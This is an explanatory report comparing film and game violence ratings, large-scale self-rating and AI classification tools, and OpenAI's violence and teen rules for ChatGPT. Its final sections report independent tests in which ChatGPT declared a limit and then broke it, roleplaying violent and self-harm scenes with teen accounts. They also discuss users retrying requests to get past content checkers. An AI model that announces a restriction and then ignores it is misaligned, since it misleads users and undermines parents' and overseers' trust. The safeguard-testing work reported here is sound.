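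In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), Przybylski and Weinstein tried to avoid two common weaknesses of research on violent games. They committed to an analysis before seeing the results, so they could not pick the most striking one afterwards. They also asked parents or carers, rather than the teenagers themselves, to judge the aggression of about 1,000 British 14- and 15-year-olds. They used official European and American ratings to measure the games' violence. They found no association between recent violent play and aggression, and no sign of a curved relationship that a straight-line test would miss.

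The study used the boards' own ratings, so its result bears directly on how boards classify games. Teenagers who played games that the boards had marked as violent were no more aggressive, according to their carers, than those who did not. But the study covered only Britain, measured the teenagers at only one point in time, and could not show what they would have been like without the games.

Experiments can separate cause from correlation because researchers randomly assign people to games. Many measure aggression minutes after a short session, for example by the loudness of the noise blast a player chooses to give an opponent. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed an influential 2010 review of this research and concluded that publication bias had exaggerated the short-term effects, since studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. In a longer experiment, Kühn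 and colleagues (2019) had adults regularly play *Grand Theft Auto V*, a violent crime game, for two months. The researchers found no meaningful increase in aggression compared with people who played *The Sims 3*, a game about domestic life, or no game.

This research gives a developer little reason to tell parents that a stricter violence setting will make their children less aggressive. It also does not show that violent material is harmless, because aggression is only one of the boards' concerns.

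### Fear, distress and justified violence

A scene can give a child nightmares without making the child aggressive, and studies of aggression do not measure that distress. The British and Australian surveys suggest that distress is a large part of what people want ratings to prevent, since suicide and self-harm rank high among their concerns.

Distress also varies greatly between people. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues that no universal boundary can work because content that most people hardly notice can seriously upset someone with a phobia or a traumatic past. In one of its examples, needle phobia, some people reported that pictures of injections in the news had made them more hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. A content descriptor or a personal setting could help here, but an age category cannot help much, because a needle scene may suit most twelve-year-olds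 and be unbearable for a particular adult.

Researchers also disagree with boards about which violence is worse. *Objectionable Online Content* (2021) argues that a superhero film may be riskier than a graphic war film, because the heroes' violence seems justified and has no bad consequences for them, whereas war films usually treat violence as serious. This argument, which is not an experimental result, conflicts with the British and American boards' leniency towards fantasy violence.

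Romer and colleagues found that parents are more lenient towards justified violence, which sharpens the conflict. If justified violence is more likely than unjustified violence to change how children behave, a board that follows parents' wishes will be most lenient where the risk is greatest. If it is not, the parents' preference is reasonable. The experiment did not measure children's behaviour, so it cannot show which is true.

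### Whether taking part makes violence worse

Research on games might be a better guide than research on films, since AI users, like players, help to shape what they see. Australia's current guidelines are based on the assumption that interactivity makes content stronger, so a game can receive a higher classification than a film with the same level of violence.

The 2025 proposals would drop this assumption except where a game reproduces a real activity. On this view, gambling for rewards in a game does so, but killing someone in a game does not. The weak findings on violent games support the change mostly indirectly, because few of the studies compare playing a violent scene with watching it.

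Asking an AI system for violence differs from playing a violent game because a player chooses among actions that a studio has prepared, whereas an AI user can name the victim, describe the wound and ask for it to be worse. None of the experiments and long-term studies above tested this. A developer could reasonably treat a story about killing an invented ogre like other fiction, but the evidence from games would be a poor basis for deciding how to respond to a user who asks every evening for a detailed account of killing a named classmate.

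### Why the evidence does not fix a threshold

Even perfect surveys would show only how many people thought a scene was safe for a twelve-year-old. Respondents might be mistaken about its effects, or might object to it for reasons unrelated to harm. Someone would also have to decide whether a bare majority was enough, and whether parents' answers should count for more than teenagers'.

Better research on harm would leave boards with a similar choice. If each additional violent scene raised aggression by the same tiny amount, harm would increase steadily from U to 18, without a jump at any particular age or level of gore. A board would still have to decide how much harm was too much and weigh it against what viewers would lose. A threshold would be easier to justify if the risk rose suddenly at some point, but Przybylski and Weinstein looked for a curved relationship and did not find one.

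Developers can still use both surveys and experiments if they say which one supports a given rule. A survey can show that most parents asked preferred less blood for a particular age group, provided the developer asked parents in the country concerned and showed them scenes its model had written. The research on games and films does not provide the evidence needed to claim that a setting prevents violence.

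## Rating at scale: questionnaires, self-rating and automated tools

Ratings boards can no longer review every new work themselves. In the year to June 2025, Australia's Classification Board made 821 classification decisions, while companies and approved software made about 405,000 under the same national scheme, nearly all for online and mobile games. Boards now leave most of the rating to game developers, streaming services and software, but they still control the criteria and check some of the results.

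### One questionnaire, many regional ratings

The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) runs the largest of these schemes. According to IARC, more than 19 million games and apps carry ratings from its system, which is free for developers. Participating ratings bodies include the American ESRB and Australia's Board.

A developer about to publish a game on a participating online store fills in a questionnaire about what the game contains. From those answers, IARC assigns an age rating and content descriptors for each region. It also adds notes on features such as in-game purchases and contact with other players. Customers see the rating for their own region, which might be 12 in one country and 16 in another. The developer also receives a certificate number that other participating stores accept in place of a new questionnaire.

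No ratings board has to see the game before it goes on sale. IARC's member authorities monitor the ratings afterwards and send any corrections to the stores electronically. The ESRB also tests products after their release. Games rated through IARC have no written summary, so parents get less explanation than they do for a game the ESRB has rated in the traditional way.

The scheme relies on developers to understand the questions and answer them honestly. The two ratings of *The Sims FreePlay*, from two stores' different questionnaires, show how much a rating can depend on the questions.

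A questionnaire also lets a board change a rule for thousands of games at once. In September 2024 Australia began requiring at least an M for games with loot boxes and an R 18+ for games with simulated gambling. The IARC tool gave an R 18+ to 7,501 games that year, up from 1,944 the year before, although its total decisions rose by only 2%. The new rule is the most likely explanation. A panel would have had to examine each of those games to get the same result.

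### Self-rating by streaming services

In Britain, some streaming services voluntarily rate their own catalogues under the BBFC's guidelines. Netflix was the first to do so. Its partnership with the BBFC reached its fifth anniversary in 2025, and their agreement runs until at least late 2028. Prime Video followed in July 2025 after a 12-month pilot. The BBFC audits Prime Video's decisions and regularly trains its staff, and it expects HBO Max to start rating its own new releases.

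A company that rates its own programmes may prefer milder ratings, since they open a programme to more viewers. The audits are the main safeguard against this. The BBFC says they ensure "the highest levels of accuracy", but its summary of the year does not give the share of ratings they change. It reports a survey in which 77% of parents had more confidence in Netflix's ratings because they were based on BBFC standards. The survey measures trust, which could be high even if the ratings were often wrong.

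Australia has written self-rating into law. The Australian Government's *National Classification Scheme Stage 1 Reform begins* explains that companies may now classify films and games through accredited classifiers, which reduces their costs. Classifiers must complete a course that the government develops with the Classification Board, pass an exam and apply for accreditation. They may not handle anything that the Board would probably refuse to classify or would rate X 18+. They send their decisions to a national database, and the Board can replace a decision after giving the classifier seven days to object.

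Accredited classifiers made 162 decisions in the year to June 2024 and 2,958 in the following year. More than half of the later decisions came from Warner Bros. Discovery, which needed ratings for 1,603 titles when it launched HBO Max in Australia. The company also reused ratings that television broadcasters had already given to programmes. The law allows this, and the Board cannot revoke those ratings.

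Netflix, Amazon and a ratings company called Spherex use software instead. A minister approves each tool on the condition that its decisions are broadly consistent with the Board's, and the law then treats those decisions as the Board's own.

### The BBFC's AI tools

The BBFC first used AI in classification to help classify HBO Max's library before the service opened in Britain in March 2026. In *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library*, Roseveare (2026) reports that the tool produces notes on possible issues in each title, such as violence, nudity or bad language. A compliance officer, the BBFC's name for an examiner, reviews the notes and decides the rating and content advice. The BBFC does not use the titles to train the AI.

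The whole catalogue took six months. The BBFC estimates that the same volume would previously have taken 1,570 working days of officers' time. These figures are hard to compare because the first is calendar time and the second is labour. Six months contain about 125 working days, so 13 officers could have done the work in that time without any AI. The tool saved about 60% of officers' time if five did the job with it, and about 20% if ten did. Neither Roseveare nor the BBFC says how many officers there were.

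It is also unclear whether officers watched each title in full or only the passages the tool had marked. If they watched only the marked passages, they would not see a stabbing that the tool had missed. Roseveare reports that the BBFC tested the technology on its main content issues, but gives no error rate.

A second tool, CLEARD, is meant to spare distributors a separate review in every country. An expert watches a work once and records what it contains, and the software uses that record to generate ratings for several countries. On 30 May 2025, the BBFC (2025) announced a pilot that would run for the rest of the year and cover only streaming and video on demand. In countries that require a regulator's approval, CLEARD would offer ratings only after receiving it.

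The technology apparently comes from the BBFC's work with the software company Dreamix. Dreamix trained a model on the BBFC's archive of notes about past titles to predict the ratings that over 100 countries would give. The BBFC then tested the model on titles that were not in its training data. Dreamix describes the results as highly accurate and equivalent to those of local authorities, but it publishes no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is as accurate for India as for Ireland.

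CLEARD's progress after the pilot is hard to follow. In June 2025 the BBFC (2025) announced that the FSK, Germany's film ratings body, was seeking accreditation that would give CLEARD's ratings legal force there, and that the tool would go on the market later that year. The BBFC's *British Board of Film Classification Named Winner of 2025 Amazon Web Services* (2025) reported a grant of up to about $50,000, plus computing credits, to speed up development. But the technology section of the BBFC's review of the year, in June 2026, covered the HBO Max tool and didn't mention CLEARD. There is no public sign that Germany has accredited CLEARD or that the tool has gone on sale, although the BBFC could be supplying it to businesses without publicity.

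The use of such tools was still disputed in Germany in March 2026. The FSF (2026), which rates television programmes, rejected a draft agreement with the state youth authorities, partly because it contained no rules on recognising technical systems. The FSF was already running a trial with two other German bodies on how to certify AI-supported rating. This suggests that official approval can be slow even where ratings bodies want it, though it does not explain what happened to CLEARD, because the draft concerned the FSF rather than the FSK.

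The British government gave the BBFC £988,856 for a third tool, Mira. The project is due to finish in September 2026. Mira scans a video and records the strength, severity and timing of each issue. The BBFC calls these records "territory-agnostic", meaning they do not depend on any country's rules. Mira automates the viewing that CLEARD leaves to an expert. If the BBFC connected the two, a work could receive ratings for many countries without anyone watching it in full.

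### Describing a scene once and rating it many times

All the multi-country systems separate describing a work's content from judging it by a particular country's standards, which a panel usually does together. IARC gets its description from a developer's answers, CLEARD from an expert and Mira from software. A rule for each country then turns the description into a rating.

For example, suppose a reviewer rates the two scenes discussed earlier, in which a hero beheads an ogre and a husband stabs his wife. The reviewer scores each scene from 0 to 4 for realism, for injury detail and for how far the context softens the violence. The numbers and both countries in this example are invented.

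- Country A worries most about realism. It doubles the realism score, adds injury detail and subtracts context.
- Country B ignores realism. It triples the injury score and subtracts context.
- In both countries, a scene that totals more than 8 is for adults only.

| Scene | Realism | Injury detail | Softening context | Total in A | Total in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogre beheading | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
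| Kitchen stabbing | 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 |

Fifteen-year-olds in Country A can see the beheading but not the stabbing, and in Country B it is the other way round. The reviewer described each scene only once, and both countries use the same limit of 8. The ratings differ because the countries weight the factors differently, so a regional default needs those weights as well as a cut-off.

Now suppose a fifteen-year-old user has set injury detail to no more than 2. An AI system can rewrite both scenes at that level. The beheading's score falls to 1 in Country A and 3 in Country B, so it is acceptable in both. The stabbing's score falls to 5 in Country B, but only to 9 in Country A, where its realism keeps it above the limit. The system would have to make the scene less realistic too, or decline to write it for that user. Users can choose milder scenes than their country requires, but they can't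 override the country's limit.

The same mistake in the description can change the rating in one country and not in another. If the reviewer had given the beheading a 3 for injury, its total in Country B would have been 6 and teenagers there would have seen it. In Country A, the total would have been 2 and the rating would have stayed the same. A successful test in one country is therefore poor evidence that the system works in another.

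The description also has to include everything that any of the countries cares about. Nobody could have predicted the Indian board's objections to *Santosh* from three scores for violence, because the objections concerned police brutality, caste and prejudice. An expert trained on British guidelines might not think to record whether a fight sets one religious community against another, and no later calculation could recover that detail. Adding a country may mean adding questions and returning to works that reviewers have already described.

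Someone must also keep the countries' rules up to date. MovieLabs' *Common Metadata Ratings*, a reference list that film companies use to label their files, covers dozens of national systems, but some entries, including the one for American film ratings, are marked as last verified in 2013. The list also shows that a country's rules may go beyond ratings. Singapore, for example, legally requires streaming services to lock films in its highest category, R21, by default until the viewer enters a PIN.

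### How often the ratings are wrong

Australia publishes the most useful figures on self-rating, because the Classification Board reports how many decisions it checked and how many it replaced. The table below gives its results for the year to June 2025. A correction may change the age rating or only the consumer advice, the Australian term for content descriptors.

| Who made the decision | Decisions | Close checks | Corrected, as a share of checks | Age rating changed, as a share of checks |
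|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARC tool | 394,619 | 4,621 | 83% | 47% |
| Netflix tool | 2,237 | 46 | 70% | 22% |
| Spherex tool | 1,110 | 19 | 58% | 21% |
| Amazon tool | 3,907 | 22 | 32% | 23% |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 62% | 34% |

The Board looked closely at decisions that already seemed doubtful, had drawn complaints or concerned sensitive content, so these figures are not overall error rates. Its IARC checks concentrated on material such as first-person shooters, gore and simulated gambling. The 2,192 games whose age rating changed were about 0.6% of everything the IARC tool rated that year, so the true error rate is at least that high. It is probably far below 47%, but it can't be narrowed down further from these figures.

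The evidence on accredited classifiers is slightly better, because the Board gave all 2,958 of their decisions at least a general check. It changed 27 age ratings, or 0.9%. This is a minimum error rate, because a general check may not reveal that a classifier overlooked a scene.

A small random sample would answer the question. If the Classification Board re-rated 400 randomly chosen IARC games and found 20 wrong age ratings, it could estimate the error rate at about 5%, plus or minus two percentage points. Targeted checks are better at finding harmful mistakes, so a board needs both kinds of check. The Board's *Classification 25–26 corporate plan on a page* lists inconsistent self-classification among its main risks.

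The mistakes also went in different directions. When the Board and its delegates changed an IARC age rating, they raised it 86% of the time, but they lowered eight of the ten Netflix ratings they changed. Ten cases are too few to show that Netflix's tool is generally too strict, and checks aimed at gory games were bound to find ratings that were too low. Still, a single accuracy figure would hide this difference, and parents would care about ratings that are too low, while adult viewers would care about ratings that are too high.

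All of these figures treat the Board's own view as correct. A second panel might disagree with the first, and having both rate the same works independently would show whether it does. The American board keeps its raters' ballots confidential, so outsiders can't measure agreement there. The research described earlier gives only indirect evidence. Bushman and colleagues' coders agreed closely on which parts of a film contained gun violence, whereas Aroyo and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a chatbot's reply was safe. The material was very different, but the contrast suggests that people describe violence more consistently than they judge whether it is acceptable. If so, boards have another reason to keep description and judgment separate.

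Language models have done poorly when asked to predict a country's rating directly from a film's dialogue, as the *CineSubBench* results for France showed. A model might do better if it only had to score realism and injury detail, and a fixed rule then applied the French threshold. Errors would also be easier to correct, because a reviewer could see whether the model had misread the scene or the rule was out of date.

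### Rating a scene as the model writes it

An AI developer could copy the questionnaire with few changes. A business building a story app would answer one set of questions about its users' ages, the countries it serves and the kinds of violence its stories need. The AI developer would use the answers to choose a default violence setting for each region, then test the app after launch, as the ESRB does with games.

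That would settle the default for the app, but the model could still write something too violent in a particular story. Checking each scene is harder because a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds, whereas the BBFC had six months for one catalogue and a person to approve every rating. Software would have to both describe and rate each scene.

The developer can use the scores before the scene exists, which is an advantage over film. The developer could instruct the model to keep injury detail at 2 or below, and a second program could check the result. The program can check a picture before the user sees it. Text usually appears as the model produces it, so the developer must either delay it until the check is complete or risk withdrawing a paragraph the user has already read.

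Conversations also make it hard to decide what counts as one scene. A user might draw out the kitchen stabbing over twenty messages, each adding a sentence or two about the woman's pain. Any one reply might pass as moderate, though together they amount to the sustained focus on suffering that the BBFC restricts. A checker would have to read the earlier messages to catch this. Without them, it could also mistake "he took her head off" for gore in a story about a chess match.

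Small error rates become serious at this scale. If the BBFC misjudged 0.5% of the 1,315 cinema films it classified in 2025, six or seven would have the wrong rating. An AI system that wrote ten million violent scenes a day with the same error rate would get 50,000 of them wrong.

Because most scenes would be acceptable, even a fairly accurate checker could also produce many false warnings. Suppose that 1% of those ten million scenes, or 100,000, exceed the limit that applies to the user. A checker catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable scenes. It misses 5,000 scenes that exceed the limit. It flags 95,000 scenes correctly and 99,000 wrongly, so more than half of its warnings are false. If people spent 30 seconds reviewing each warning, the work would take about 1,600 hours a day, or roughly 200 full-time reviewers, and users would have to wait for the reviews.

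Errors also add up within a single story. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of breaking the limit, a story of 40 replies has about an 18% chance of containing at least one that does, assuming the errors are independent. Unlike a film distributor, a user who wants to get past the limit can make many attempts in an afternoon and keep whichever one succeeds. If a checker misses 5% of excessive scenes, someone who asks for 20 different versions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

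The developer can choose which kind of mistake the checker makes more often. In an app for nine-year-olds, the developer could set it to block anything doubtful and accept that some battle scenes will be tamer than they need to be. In a drafting tool for adults, novelists would lose more when the checker wrongly flagged a scene, and a violent scene it missed would usually do less damage.

Audits would need to change too. When the BBFC audits Prime Video, it examines programmes that any subscriber can watch. To audit an AI system the same way, auditors would have to read users' private stories. Developers could avoid much of this by auditing replies to invented requests, but those requests would need to resemble real ones, including long conversations and repeated attempts.

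## How AI systems handle violence by default, and what tests of them show

OpenAI's published rules let its models write most violent fiction and restrict only extreme gore, with tighter rules for users under 18. Independent testers have caught ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, breaking the under-18 rule on violent roleplay. But they tested its responses about self-harm in much more detail than its violent fiction, so their results can't show how often it breaks the rules in violent stories. Anthropic, Google, xAI and other developers write their own policies, so OpenAI's rules are a detailed example rather than an industry standard.

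### OpenAI's rule on gore

The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec sorts difficult content into three groups (OpenAI, 2025). The only "prohibited" content, which a model must never produce, is sexual content involving minors. "Restricted" content includes detailed instructions for making weapons. A model may translate or edit such material if the user supplies it, but may not write it from scratch, even in a fictional or historical setting. Gore is "sensitive" content, which a model may produce where the context suits it.

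Under the rule, models should not generate "extreme gore" unless the context makes it appropriate, for example in science, history, news or art. The rule covers text, pictures and sound, including the noises of violence. It also applies when users ask for the gore in code or in another language.

OpenAI does not define "extreme gore" in the rule, and both worked examples that follow it are about sex. The artistic exception is also hard to interpret, because almost any request for a violent story could count as artistic. The exception could allow extreme gore only where the story needs it, or it could allow almost all extreme gore except what someone wants for its own sake. OpenAI says the public document may leave out some details of its policy, so its staff may have a more precise test.

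The beheaded ogre would probably pass on either reading, since one severed head in a fast-moving fight is hard to call extreme. The kitchen stabbing is more doubtful. A page about a woman bleeding to death might count as extreme if it described the wound closely, but a serious novel about domestic violence has a good claim to the exception. OpenAI's rule resembles CERO's list of banned expressions in that both depend on how extreme a depiction is and neither requires evidence of harm. The exception makes OpenAI's rule much looser, because CERO can refuse an extremely cruel scene however artistic the game is.

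The rule sets no limit below extreme gore, and it has no equivalent of the steps from "mild" to "moderate" to "strong" in the British guidelines. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users mean well and never to refuse a request unless the rules require it, so a model should normally write an ordinary fight scene. It has to judge from context how much blood to include. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate gets swearing without asking for it. Similarly, a request for a realistic scene in the trenches of 1916 could lead the model to include wounds and corpses.

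A bloodless story can still break other rules. OpenAI's rule on extremism bars models from praising or aiding extremist agendas that promote violence, though they may describe these agendas factually or critically. A story celebrating a terrorist group's massacre could break this rule even if it mentioned no wounds. India's guidelines also object to glorifying violence, but OpenAI's rule is narrower and does not stop a model from writing an admiring story about a fictional assassin.

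### Who can change the rule

Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. "Root" rules, such as the ban on weapon-making instructions, apply in every conversation. The gore rule is one level lower, at "system". OpenAI can change a system rule by adding its own instructions to a conversation, but businesses and users cannot. OpenAI says some rules may need to vary with the product or the user's age. The two levels had equal authority until OpenAI separated them in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

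Businesses and users therefore can't override the gore rule, but OpenAI can lift it for a particular group without rewriting the document. The rule's exceptions also give businesses some indirect control. A company that sells a drafting tool to horror novelists, for example, can tell the model that its users are writing horror fiction, which is an artistic context. OpenAI gives businesses wide freedom to be stricter because it expects customers to leave those that are too strict.

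The model should also comply if a novelist pastes in a gory chapter and asks for a translation or a grammar check, because the novelist already has the material, but it should not add gore. Writing the next chapter is a new request, and any extreme gore in it would be allowed only under the artistic exception.

After OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and businesses supported a "grown-up mode". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts while still prohibiting uses such as sexual deepfakes. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date. If it included gore, what had been a hard limit would become a setting that adults could adjust.

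OpenAI has updated the Model Spec at least twice since October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its release notes for those updates focus on teenagers and do not mention the gore rule. Both updates included small edits, so the rule's exact wording may have changed, but OpenAI would probably have mentioned a major policy change in the notes.

### What may vary by country

OpenAI allows its models to follow local law, but it requires disclosures that ratings boards do not require of film distributors. If the law requires a model to omit something the Model Spec would otherwise permit, the model must tell the user in each affected response what type of material is missing and why, without revealing the material itself. The model must also identify anything it has added for legal reasons.

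If a country's law barred ChatGPT from depicting police brutality, a user there who asked for a story like *Santosh* would get a version without the beating and a note saying the law required the omission. Having to include the note could become tiresome in a long project, since a novelist might see it in forty replies, but users would know that a different version could exist. Buyers of a cut Japanese game may never learn that.

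The duty covers only omissions that the law requires. This provision does not require a notice to the user if ChatGPT leaves out gore under OpenAI's own rule, or writes a mild battle because nobody asked for a bloody one.

A separate OpenAI commitment limits regional defaults based on taste. In ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products, localisation should never override any principle above "guideline", the lowest level of authority, except to comply with the law. The gore rule is above that level, so on a plain reading OpenAI could not permit more gore in Sweden just because Swedish viewers are thought to mind it less. It could adapt guideline-level matters such as tone, and perhaps the amount of blood in an ordinary battle scene. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principle but does not require it, so a story app could have different settings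 for Mumbai and Manchester.

The table below combines these rules with the ones for teenagers, which the next part explains.

| Content | Default for adults | Who can change it | Under-18s in ChatGPT | Variation by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violence in fiction | The model writes it and judges the detail from context | Businesses and users | Extra care with graphic violence | Local law; possibly tone and style |
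| Extreme gore | The model avoids it outside artistic, news, historical, scientific and similar contexts | Only OpenAI, though others can supply a suitable context | Extra care, through a setting teenagers cannot turn off | Local law |
| First-person violent roleplay | General rules on gore and harm apply | Businesses and users, within those rules | The model should refuse, even if the scene is not graphic | Local law |
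| Detailed instructions for violence | The model refuses | Nobody | The model refuses, and gives less practical information about weapons | Local law cannot loosen the rule |
| Praise for violent extremism | The model refuses | Nobody | The model refuses | Local law cannot loosen the rule |

### The rules for teenagers

OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec in December 2025, for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists areas in which models should take extra care with teenagers, including self-harm, sexualised roleplay, dangerous activities and "graphic or explicit content". In the release notes, OpenAI adds that the model should refuse "violent immersive roleplay". OpenAI treats these principles as safeguards on top of its hard rules, so a teenager cannot remove them by asking.

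ChatGPT for Teens followed worldwide, with a launch on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI expected to finish within two weeks, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists violence among the higher-risk areas that its default protections cover, alongside self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and explicit sexual or graphic content. Teenagers use the same underlying model as adults, with different settings, instructions and filters. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. OpenAI's picture of its parental controls shows a setting for sensitive content, which suggests that a parent with a linked account can change it. If so, the setting works somewhat like an American R rating, because a parent can allow the child to see stronger material.

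The August update also made the roleplay rule more specific. The model "should not enable first-person sexual or violent roleplay" with under-18s, even if nothing is graphic or explicit. Read literally, this prevents a 17-year-old from playing a hero who fights an ogre voiced by ChatGPT. The same teenager could ask for a third-person story about the fight, and in the United States could buy a ticket to an R-rated film about it without a parent.

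The four boards' written rules contain no separate test of this kind for taking part in violence, and the research on games described earlier gives little direct support for one. OpenAI's stricter rule may have more to do with a teenager's relationship with a chatbot than with the violence, since the same passage of the Under-18 Principles also covers friendship, feelings and romance.

OpenAI's principles also use one wide age band, from 13 to 17, while the BBFC, the CBFC and CERO all divide the teenage years into more than one category. A single band has to be too strict for some 17-year-olds or too lenient for some 13-year-olds, and OpenAI does not explain in its public rules on violence which it prefers. Meta, by contrast, has used PG-13 as a reference point for teenagers' accounts.

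In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI tightened its limits on the related subjects of weapons and past mass attacks, including giving under-18s less practical information about weapons (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 2026) reports that the tighter limits for teenagers apply even where a question "appears harmless". OpenAI also plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

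These limits concern information about real weapons rather than depicted violence, but the two can overlap. A 15-year-old writing a story about the American Civil War might reasonably ask how long a soldier took to reload a rifle. If ChatGPT declines, the battle scene loses some realism but is just as violent. Ratings boards similarly give up some realism when they object to techniques that viewers could copy, though the BBFC looks at how a finished scene presents the technique and can consider the historical setting.

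### Finding out who is under 18

All of ChatGPT's rules for teenagers depend on identifying which users are under 18. OpenAI places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18. Fortune (2026) notes that the company estimates ages but does not verify them. The software bases its estimate on signals such as how old the account is, when the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they have stated. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it by proving their age through an outside verification company.

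In December 2025 OpenAI said that it would default to the under-18 version when it was not confident about someone's age. This makes it less likely that a 14-year-old will get the adult rules on gore and roleplay, but it also puts more adults under the teenage rules. A 40-year-old crime writer, for example, may get milder scenes and not know why.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, which advises families about media, tested the first kind of mistake in September 2026. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, adult testers opened several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved an account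 to the teen version.

The test used too few accounts to give an overall failure rate, but it is still evidence of a serious weakness. If the software caught half of all such accounts within a week, five accounts would all escape only about 3% of the time, assuming independent chances. The chances may not have been independent, since the testers were adults in one part of California following similar scripts. The software may also need more than a week of activity to change its estimate of a user's age. But a system that defaults to caution when unsure should arguably have reacted to a user who said "I'm 13", whatever the age on the account.

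The institute did not test how often ChatGPT mistakes adults for teenagers. Without that figure, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether a more sensitive age check would be worth the inconvenience to adults.

### OpenAI's own tests

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published by OpenAI in March 2026, describes a test of how well the company's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. The test uses 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the document, each with a note on what a good answer would contain. OpenAI's researchers wrote these with help from its models and reviewed them by hand. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models under test, also served as the grader and scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers counted a response as compliant only if its median score was 6 or 7.

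GPT-5 Thinking had the highest score, complying 89% of the time, but it graded its own answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the newest models tested, scored 87%, and the older GPT-4o scored 72%. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

These scores are very limited evidence about how AI systems handle violence. The test averages fewer than three conversations per point, and Guo and Wolfe report no separate result for gore. If three conversations tested the gore rule, a single failure would lower its score from 100% to 67%. The conversations are also text-only and represent simple, everyday use, so they would not show what happens when someone spends an hour trying to talk the model into a bloodier scene, or whether an image generator applies the same standard as a chatbot. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores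 do not reflect how often each situation arises in practice.

OpenAI has also begun to include tests of under-18 safeguards in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. These tests cover violence, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content and age-restricted goods. They use deliberately difficult cases, so their failure rates would overstate how often an ordinary teenager meets the same problems. A single score for violence would also need a breakdown to be useful here, because a model might reliably refuse to help a teenager plan an attack and still write a far gorier battle than OpenAI intended, or do the reverse.

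### The independent test of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the most detailed outside test of the new teen version of ChatGPT. It tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before the launch, from 13 July to 17 August 2026, and repeated the same prompts afterwards, from 25 August to 28 September, sending more than 4,000 in all. It then rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep them off it until independent tests showed that the protections worked.

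The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* sensibly compares the same prompts before and after the launch. But OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that it can't separate the two effects. It did not measure how often its testers agreed with one another, did not test image generation, and used only accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area. The institute discloses funding from both philanthropy and industry, including the makers of some of the products it evaluates. OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

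The testers found that ChatGPT sometimes announced a limit and then ignored it. When they asked it to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it replied that it would not play someone threatening self-harm in that way. In the next sentence it began the scene, speaking as a bystander who freezes as she raises the weapon. In another test, a father and daughter are at a carnival when a shooting starts. ChatGPT promised to keep the violence "non-graphic" and then narrated the father's escape in the first person, including his thoughts about finding cover.

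Both replies broke the August rule, which bars violent roleplay with under-18s even if it is not graphic. The testers had got past the limit in the same way before the launch, so the new wording had not fixed the problem in these cases. But neither published extract contains gore. The BBFC would probably allow the carnival scene, as quoted, at 12. The gun scene is closer to self-harm, a leading concern in the British and Australian surveys. The examples are better evidence that ChatGPT follows its rule inconsistently than that it exposes teenagers to extreme violence.

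The institute also reports no failure rate for violent roleplay. Two failures in four attempts would suggest a rule that barely works, while two in two hundred would suggest one that usually does. The institute gives much fuller results for other subjects:

| Subject | What the institute tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis referral | ChatGPT named a hotline, a professional or a medical resource in 77% of replies before the launch and 74% after |
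| Romantic and sexual roleplay | Requests for such roleplay before and after the launch | It refused them all, though it sometimes slipped into the role of a partner when the wording was less direct |
| Homework | 80 requests to complete an assignment with the tutoring mode off | It completed all 80 after the launch, up from about 80% before |
| Violent roleplay | Requests to act out violent scenes | The institute describes failures but gives no rate |
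| Violent images | Not tested | None |

The institute's priorities explain part of this difference. Violence is not among the five severe harms it tests for, which it calls "Red Lines": suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, beliefs detached from reality, and disordered eating. ChatGPT missed the institute's 95% standard for three of the five, which was enough for the worst safety rating. The overall verdict would probably have been the same even if ChatGPT had handled every violent scene perfectly.

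Parental alerts show the same gap. Before the launch, OpenAI said that it could notify parents about suicide, self-harm and violent activity. The institute's dedicated test of the alerts used four invented teenagers, all in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, so it did not cover a teenager who describes a plan to hurt someone else. None of more than a dozen accounts triggered an alert within an hour. OpenAI later said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had been linked for less time.

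The testers could not detect any meaningful difference between how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds, in topics, language or anything else. This fits OpenAI's single band for teenagers. Film ratings boards, by contrast, use their categories mostly to distinguish between ages like these.

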